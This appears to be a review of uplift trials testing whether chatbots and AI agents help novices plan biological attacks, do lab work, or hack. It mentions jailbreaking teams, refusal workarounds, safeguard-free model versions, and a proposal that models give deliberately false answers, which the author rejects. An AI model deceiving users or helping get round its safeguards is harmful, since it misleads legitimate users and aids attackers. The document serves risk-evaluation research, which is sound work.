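Since 2023, researchers have run several trials of this kind for biological attacks, assessing written answers and plans instead of laboratory work. The early trials found little or no uplift, but by 2025 novices using chatbots were answering difficult biology questions far more accurately than novices using web search. There is less evidence that chatbots help novices write a plan that would work, partly because most of the people who wrote plans in these trials already knew some biology.

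### The first trials

RAND ran one of the earliest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 teams of three people play attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, each a different model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person to write a plan. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and the researchers combined the two kinds of score:

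viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 points and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the chatbots' effect. No plan reached the 7 points needed to count as satisfactory. The trial is decent evidence that 2023 chatbots couldn't turn a bad plan into a good one, but it could easily have missed a small benefit.

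The study is also weak evidence about novices, because the researchers wanted each of the 12 teams to include someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. They added two teams with little knowledge of either. Both had a chatbot, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, two of the three lowest scores among the study's 15 plans. But no similar team worked without a chatbot, so we don't know whether these two teams would have done worse with search alone.

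The last of the 15 teams was made up of skilled jailbreakers, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. That score is somewhat inflated, because the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the team did well because it read published research diligently, not because of jailbreaks. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a chatbot.

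Refusals are another reason for caution. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but its users spent time checking its answers. The trial measured the help a public chatbot gave in 2023 with its safeguards on, which was probably less than the model could have given without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial that partly avoided this problem. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists graded the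 answers out of ten without knowing who had used the chatbot.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. GPT-4 didn't save time either, but the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so there was little to save. The gain in completeness may partly reflect that chatbots tend to write long, detailed answers, while people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find.

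The table isn't good evidence that experts benefit more than beginners, because OpenAI gave only the experts a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse risky questions. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so we probably can't learn much from them about people with no training in biology.

Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without a correction that made the test stricter. Some correction was reasonable, because OpenAI measured five outcomes in two groups, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But a stricter test is also more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in safety testing. I would not put much weight on whether the result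 was statistically significant. OpenAI's summary, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", seems about right.

### Much larger gains with the models of 2025

The strongest evidence that chatbots help novices comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues. It was run jointly by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Ten of the 57 participants had no technical background. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between chatbots and search. The other 47 typically did one long task each, usually involving programming, with or without chatbots. Scale AI describes ten tasks from eight sets of test questions, with the longest task taking up to 13 hours.

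Participants in the chatbot group could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. This let them compare answers, as a real offender might, whereas most earlier studies tested one model at a time.

The main result was that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Strictly speaking, this is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares them:

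odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy was about 5% with search only and just over 17% with chatbots, or about 3.4 times as high. This is a large gain, but novices with chatbots still got more than four in five answers wrong. Some tests were very strict, giving credit only to participants who picked out every correct statement from a list.

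The gain varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Average score with search only | Average score with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Chatbots gave no advantage on the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given every participant the key published paper, so much of the search for the right source was already done. If so, chatbots help novices partly by finding and choosing information, and a person who already has the right document gains much less. But this was only one set of tasks. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, and some of the models refused to answer.

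### Novices, experts and models working alone

Novices with chatbots outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

These comparisons suggest that novices with a chatbot could answer some difficult questions about as well as a specialist working alone and in a hurry, and that few of them could have done so with a search engine. They don't show that a chatbot gives a novice a virologist's expertise. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, while the novices had ample time. In practice, experts can usually ask colleagues, and they can also use chatbots.

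The models alone sometimes scored much higher than the novices who used them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the average of the novices with chatbots. On another test of biology research skills, the model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The novices must sometimes have rejected a correct answer, or asked the question in a way that produced a worse one. About 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, but checking doesn't help much if the checker knows far less than the source. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

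The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with chatbots scored 27.8% on the questions used in the study, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This could mean that people and models work well together on less structured problems. However, the researchers ended that test early because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. Participants had been asked not to look at the answers, but I still trust this result less than the others.

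Novices could gain more from newer models. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to the *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the new model, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology troubleshooting test, about twice what the novices scored with 2025 models. The two studies ran the test somewhat differently, but a novice who only copied the new model's answers would probably outscore most participants in the earlier study.

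Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyse what participants had written, and found that 89.6% of those with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty getting past refusals. This is weaker evidence about safeguards than it first appears. They didn't ask participants to rate the difficulty, so the figure would include anyone who ran into refusals and didn't mention them. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, which most novices lack. Even so, the high scores would be hard to explain if refusals had been a serious obstacle.

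Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because users who are refused know to try another approach, while users who get a false answer waste time on it. This would be a bad policy for a public chatbot because some people with legitimate questions would get false answers, and users who knew about the practice would have reason to distrust true answers too.

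### How convincing is the Scale AI and SecureBio study?

The results on the written and multiple-choice tests come from only ten people, so how widely they apply depends largely on whether those ten resemble other people without a scientific background. Each person answered many questions, which makes the estimates for this group more precise but does not make the group more representative.

Alternating between conditions also lets knowledge carry over. Participants who learned some virology from a chatbot on Monday could use that knowledge in the search condition on Tuesday, which would make the measured uplift too small.

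The lack of blinding, by contrast, probably exaggerated the chatbots' benefit. Participants knew when they had no chatbot, and some may have expected to fail and given up sooner. Most participants in the written tasks were paid hourly, with no bonus for correct answers. As the researchers point out, that removed a reason to cheat, but it also removed a reason to keep searching when a question was hard. A motivated person with a search engine might have scored well above 5%.

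I doubt that these flaws explain most of the result. Even the lower end of the confidence interval is a large effect, chatbots helped on seven of the eight test sets, and graders can't favour one group when the questions are multiple-choice. The bigger problem is that the test, like any benchmark, supplied the questions, while a person planning an attack has to work out which questions matter and has nobody to mark the answers.

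Overconfidence would make this worse. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with chatbots and about 35% with search alone. Chatbots therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but not enough for a novice to rely on feeling certain.

Suppose a plan depends on k independent decisions, and the planner gets each one right with probability p. The chance that all of them are right is:

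chance of a fully correct plan = pᵏ

If we borrow the scores for human pathogens and assume a plan requires five decisions, the chance of getting all five right is about 0.001% with search (0.104⁵) and 1.2% with chatbots (0.413⁵). The chatbot makes a correct plan about a thousand times more likely, but the plan still fails almost 99 times out of 100. Real decisions differ in difficulty, and planners can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these aren't real-world estimates, but they show how the same result could accurately be described as an enormous uplift or as a very low chance of success.

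### Written plans in the developers' own trials

AI developers also run trials before releasing a model, and some require participants to write a whole plan. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In results Anthropic published in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

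The trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop biological weapons. That is a sensible standard for a company deciding on precautions, but it is much easier to meet than showing that the model would help, so the decision is not itself evidence of uplift.

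Several later trials used experts. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), people with PhD-level knowledge did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic reported that PhD biologists earned 64% of the available points with a model and 37% without one. That difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

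These results show uplift for people who already know the field, but they don't establish how much a novice would benefit from the same model. A novice has more to learn, so the relative gain could be larger even if the finished plan is worse.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of how much the user's knowledge matters. Specialists in biology and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model, generally using a version without its usual refusals. They then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biology specialists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They judged the scenarios largely feasible.

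For the first time, Anthropic also had its STEM Fellows attempt something similar. Their plans were rated only marginally feasible because of significant gaps in laboratory procedure and practical planning. The fellows said the model helped them sort good ideas from bad ones, but that they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. A novice would presumably find this harder. But the fellows were trying to design a new or enhanced agent, which is more difficult than copying a known one.

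The model's mistakes, according to Anthropic, included scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, guessed figures for yield and dose, and overstated claims about what a design could achieve. It also told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then readily changed the plan when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while others carried them into the plan.

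This is probably the document's most important observation for novices, because a model that corrects its mistakes only when challenged is much more useful to someone who can spot them. The problem may extend beyond written plans. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) finds that the models in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial often gave incorrect advice.

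However, the specialists and the fellows all had the model, so their ratings do not measure uplift against a control group. A rating of 2 compares the model with what an expert imagines a search engine would provide, and experts may judge that poorly, especially for beginners.

Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that the gap between generalists and specialists is narrowing. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.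 No team worked without the model to test this, and even the generalists had doctorates in microbiology.

OpenAI and Google have published less direct evidence about novices. In their safety documents for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they reported that the models, working alone, beat expert virologists on the virology troubleshooting test. But the Scale AI and SecureBio study found that novices using a model may get only about half as many answers right as the model does alone.

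### What developers and researchers conclude

Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed this threshold, and that it treats its recent models as having passed it to be conservative. It also judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

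Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes a stronger claim, that Fable 5 provides "significant uplift". But the company's ratings for Mythos 5.1, which it considers comparable to those for the previous model, are more mixed than that wording suggests. "A malicious actor" could also be a trained biologist, for whom the evidence is better. The answer also depends on which model a person can use, since Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model from June 2026, to be limited. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest general model, Fable 5.2, still has strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted version.

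Opinion at RAND seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2024, Mouton and colleagues concluded that language models could not usefully assist in planning a biological attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Models had improved greatly in between, but the two publications also rest on different kinds of evidence. Mouton and colleagues compared teams with and without chatbots, while Brent and McKelvey argue from examples of the guidance models give. Such examples can show that the guidance exists, but not how much it would help a novice.

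Chatbots now appear to help novices substantially with biological knowledge. They probably help somewhat with planning too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Chemical weapons and explosives

None of the controlled trials above tested chemical weapons or explosives. For chemistry, three experts rated Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests. Two found it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, the same as the median rating in biology, but none of the three gave that rating. The experts may have tried different scenarios or questioned the model with different levels of skill, but three ratings are too few to tell.

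Anthropic's threshold for models that help people with basic technical backgrounds covers both chemical and biological weapons, but all three automated tests it used for that threshold concern biology, so its judgement about chemical weapons rests on much less evidence. Models that help novices with biology questions probably give them some help with chemistry too. But the size of the gain depends on how much a novice could already find by searching, which could be quite different in the two fields.

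Novices can probably find a lot about explosives through search alone, since the US Department of Justice found in 1997 that detailed instructions were already easy to obtain. A chatbot would have less new information to offer, so its advantage would have to come from picking out sound instructions and explaining them. Novices would then have to recognise when it had picked badly. There is some reason to doubt that many could, because participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study were wrong more than half the time when they felt certain.

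## Do chatbots help novices do the laboratory work?

Few researchers have tested novices in a real laboratory. Active Site ran the largest trial so far, from June to August 2025. Participants with chatbots did not complete the main sequence of tasks more often than participants with search alone, but they got somewhat further through most of the steps. The trial was too small to establish how much the chatbots helped. Researchers disagree about whether the novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill or because the chatbots gave them bad advice.

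### What participants had to do

The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 in the search arm could use only the ordinary web. The 77 in the chatbot arm could also use models without safety classifiers, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which were among the best available that summer.

The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth was measuring genetic material. The researchers used unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks, so even someone who completed them all would not have made anything dangerous.

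Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no methods. Participants had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but staff taught them only safety. Half of them came from biological fields, so many were novices at laboratory work but not at biology.

Participants had no teacher to correct their mistakes, which made this harder in some ways than learning in a university laboratory. It was also easier in some ways than a real attempt, since they had a working laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site also notes that scientists generally consider the harmless virus easier to make than influenza.

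### Little difference at the end, more along the way

| Task | Succeeded with chatbots | Succeeded with search only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

In the chatbot arm, 5.2% of participants succeeded at all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the search arm (P = 0.759). The P value means that if chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

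Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the search arm. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The chatbot arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The six-day difference partly reflects the chatbot arm's higher success rate, because the calculation counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period.

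Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was larger (79.7% versus 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection random assignment gives against differences between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a false positive more likely. The result for growing cells therefore suggests uplift but is not conclusive.

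Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval, and about an 85% probability that chatbots helped at all.

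The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered main outcome. However, it uses much more of the data, and other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar estimates. Its interval happens to have the same upper limit as the interval for the main outcome, but that one describes something different and is based on only the nine people who completed all three core tasks.

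Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the chatbot arm had a higher completion rate than the other arm on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because people can reach the fifth step only if they have completed the fourth, so an arm that gets more people started can stay ahead all the way through. In an analysis that accounted for how far each person got, the estimated probability that chatbots helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

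The chatbots therefore probably gave novices a modest advantage, particularly in getting started. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might be more likely to finish in six months, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

### Wrong answers from the chatbots

Chatbots seemed to help least with assembling DNA. The first step, working out on a computer which components were needed, required no manual skill, but the chatbots often suggested the wrong components. Participants in the chatbot arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than those in the search arm, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

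In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published a new analysis of this task based on participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people in the chatbot arm, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Since only 12 people completed the task, most seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

Many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong components, and another four used the right components with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

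Bad plans and poor execution both seem to have mattered. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an approach that could not have worked and 17 had a workable one. If better advice had given all 60 a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The success rate in the chatbot arm would have been 32%, compared with 18% for search alone. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it shows how much a chatbot might help by improving people's plans, even if their laboratory skills stayed the same.

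Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, repeating the trial with newer models could show more uplift. Novices who get past this step might still fail at the next one.

### Difficulty asking, and skills that are hard to put into words

A novice may not know which details to include in a question or recognise that an answer is wrong. Participants in the chatbot arm sent an average of 23 messages a day, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more photographs. The estimates are imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide some of the benefit of heavier use.

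Chatbots did not noticeably make up for differences in ability either. Participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the relationship was about equally strong in both arms.

Participants in both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. That is plausible, but the ranking exaggerates YouTube's advantage over chatbots as a class, because people who found chatbots most helpful could split their votes among several products.

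Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with chatbots came to think the tools helped less, while those without them increasingly believed that chatbots would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the tasks were probably about equally discouraging for both. People who only imagine using a chatbot may overestimate how much it helps, so experts' guesses about how much a novice would gain may also be too high.

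The need for manual skill didn't stop everyone. In the search arm, 55% of participants managed to grow cells without a mentor, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from one. The chatbots did worst on a task that began at a computer, where one might have expected them to be most useful.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

The trial's results were much less impressive than the same models' scores on written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8% of questions right on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering in their own specialties. On the version of that test used by Zhang and colleagues, novices with chatbots did about five times as well as novices with search. In the laboratory,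 the best estimate was that they did only 1.4 times as well on a typical task.

One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, while novices in a laboratory have to work out what to ask. They also have to follow the chatbot's advice, notice whether it worked and go back with more questions if it didn't, whereas a test ends with the answer.

Participants' lack of practice with chatbots may also have hidden some of what the models could do. METR notes that developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both explanations could be true, since a benchmark can exaggerate how much a model helps today's novices while a trial underestimates how much it will help people who have used chatbots for years.

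### Watching ten people at Los Alamos

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees with no experience in laboratory biology and gave them a common three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model older than most of those in the Active Site trial.

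Three of the five chatbot users completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five others. After a second attempt, four chatbot users and three of the others had completed it. A laboratory test then confirmed that three of the chatbot users and two of the others had made the intended product.

These numbers are compatible with a large benefit or none. If four first-attempt successes were distributed at random among ten people, the chatbot group would get at least three of them about a quarter of the time. The researchers also advised participants who were stuck, so even the search group had some expert help. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do alone, and the advice may have hidden part of the chatbot's effect.

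The researchers learned more by watching volunteers than they could have from success rates alone, which don't show why someone failed. While preparing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting untrained people to find it easier than text. Instead, volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. It also confused them by repeatedly telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

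ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid that problem, but participants complained that its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work. Such detail may raise a chatbot's score on written tests, but it can apparently make the chatbot less useful to beginners, who can't easily tell what to skip.

Detailed records of how people use a chatbot can explain a result that success rates leave unclear. The later analysis of Active Site's notebooks also explained such a result.

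### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

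| Forecasters | With search only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The groups were small, so the differences between them could partly be chance. But forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed. Four of the 77 people in the chatbot arm succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate, far below the 27% the forecasters predicted.

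The trial is much weaker evidence against the relative benefit forecasters expected. Their expected rise from 12% to 27% is a risk ratio of 2.25, which falls inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the main outcome. They may have been wrong mainly about how hard the tasks were, and only partly about how much chatbots help. The virologists' predicted success rates were the furthest from the observed rates, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4.

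Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, since the trial covered only some of the steps between wanting to cause an outbreak and succeeding.

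The forecasters also predicted that 7% of the chatbot arm would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They did so before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how often wrong advice had derailed participants and how much newer models had improved. If the new analysis is right, the success rate will probably rise faster than forecast.

### Is practical skill still the barrier?

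On one reading, the trial confirms that chatbots help people with information much more than with physical work. Chan and colleagues take roughly this view in their September 2026 review of the field, and consider hands-on skill a substantial barrier. The low success rates in both arms support this view, as does the failure of 17 people who had a workable approach to assembling DNA.

But much of this "tacit knowledge" is easier to acquire than the term suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak think a person can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They point out that thousands of students, including some still at school, learn the basics every year.

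Those students usually have teachers, equipment and other people to learn from, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone working alone in secret could do. Still, without a teacher, most of Active Site's participants learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half learned to grow cells. Doing several different things correctly within eight weeks was harder. Jia and colleagues' distinction is useful for asking which skills a harmful project needs, instead of whether novices have "tacit knowledge" in general.

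Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following computer instructions written by an OpenAI model. A novice would still need access to such a robot and a way to handle its failures, so automation probably helps a well-equipped group more than it helps one person at home.

On the other reading, the trial was too small, and the chatbots it tested are now too old, for its result to be reassuring. The earlier power calculation showed that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. The statistical model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 similar novices succeeded with search alone, the model's best estimate is that about 87 of 1,000 would succeed with chatbots, with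 an interval of about 45 to 155.

The data are therefore consistent with chatbots having somewhat reduced the number of novices who succeed, barely changed it, or more than doubled it. They are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase, at least for these people, tasks and models. This was useful evidence against the most alarming predictions for mid-2025. It is much less useful for setting a limit on what chatbots can do now, because the interval covers uncertainty about the trial's participants but not about later models.

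Evidence on newer models comes mostly from the quality of their advice. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis that found current models could accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. This makes bad advice a less likely obstacle, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance. A laboratory trial could show that, but the most recent one with novices in Chan and colleagues' review of uplift studies is Active Site's. Active Site plans to repeat its trial, though with the same number of participants it could easily fail to detect a doubling again.

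## Can AI turn an unskilled person into a hacker or fraudster?

Hacking and much fraud require only a computer, unlike making a virus, which takes a laboratory and practical skill. Novices who used chatbots from 2025 showed little measurable improvement at hacking. By April 2026, AI agents could complete the same practice attacks almost unaided, but the researchers who showed this didn't test novices. AI has also made personalised scam emails very cheap, but researchers sent the emails in the main experiments, so we know much less about what an unskilled sender would achieve.

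### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-experts hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half worked without AI.

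Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, and included three complete attacks, each made up of a chain of questions.

The differences in completion rates for full attacks between participants with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

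A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 38% of about 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of about 40 without it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −2 to +38 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, because both gains are uncertain. It would fit a pattern from other studies called skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers most, but Aguirre and colleagues describe their own evidence for it as limited.

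Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only people who finished may also hide some of the benefit. If AI helps a slow beginner finish a challenge they would otherwise have abandoned, their time makes the AI group look slower.

Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Because of these refusals, this trial, like RAND's early biology trial, probably understates what the models could do.

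### Help in getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve a person's chances at every stage.

The distinction matters because improvements at each step multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI raises the chance to 90% on the first step only, about 12% of novices finish. If it raises the chance to 90% on all five steps, about 59% finish. Onboarding uplift alone would therefore leave most novices stuck at a later step.

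The pattern could also arise because only people who get past the early questions can show any benefit on the later ones, which leaves a trial with much less data about the later stages. Early questions also tend to be easier, and chatbots from 2025 may have been better at easy questions. The trial is reasonable evidence that chatbots helped novices start, but weak evidence that they gave no help afterwards.

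Help getting started could matter more outside a trial than inside one. RAND's participants had already agreed to spend hours on hacking challenges and had been given a target. A curious teenager at home might lose interest after the first confusing error message. If a chatbot gets that teenager past the first hour, it adds a possible attacker, even if most such people never finish anything. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

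"Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who relies on programs that other people wrote. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a benchmark from Che, Poveda and colleagues at Scale AI, tested whether code written by mid-2025 models would help such people. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that experts had checked and divided into steps. On average, participants with model-written code got 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks.

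A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less clear. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random participant with the code would outperform a random participant without it, where 50% would mean no difference. With only eight tasks, this analysis could easily miss a modest effect, so the two results don't conflict. But getting one step further doesn't always mean finishing, and an attacker who stops one step short usually gains nothing.

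Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. Among people who worked in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be a statistical illusion, because people who score badly through bad luck tend to do better next time whatever help they get.

### When the model does the hacking

A chatbot gives advice, and the user has to carry it out. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, read the results and select the next step until it reaches a goal or stops without reaching it.

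In a follow-up published in June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using two models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had had eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and mostly stepped in only when a process had frozen.

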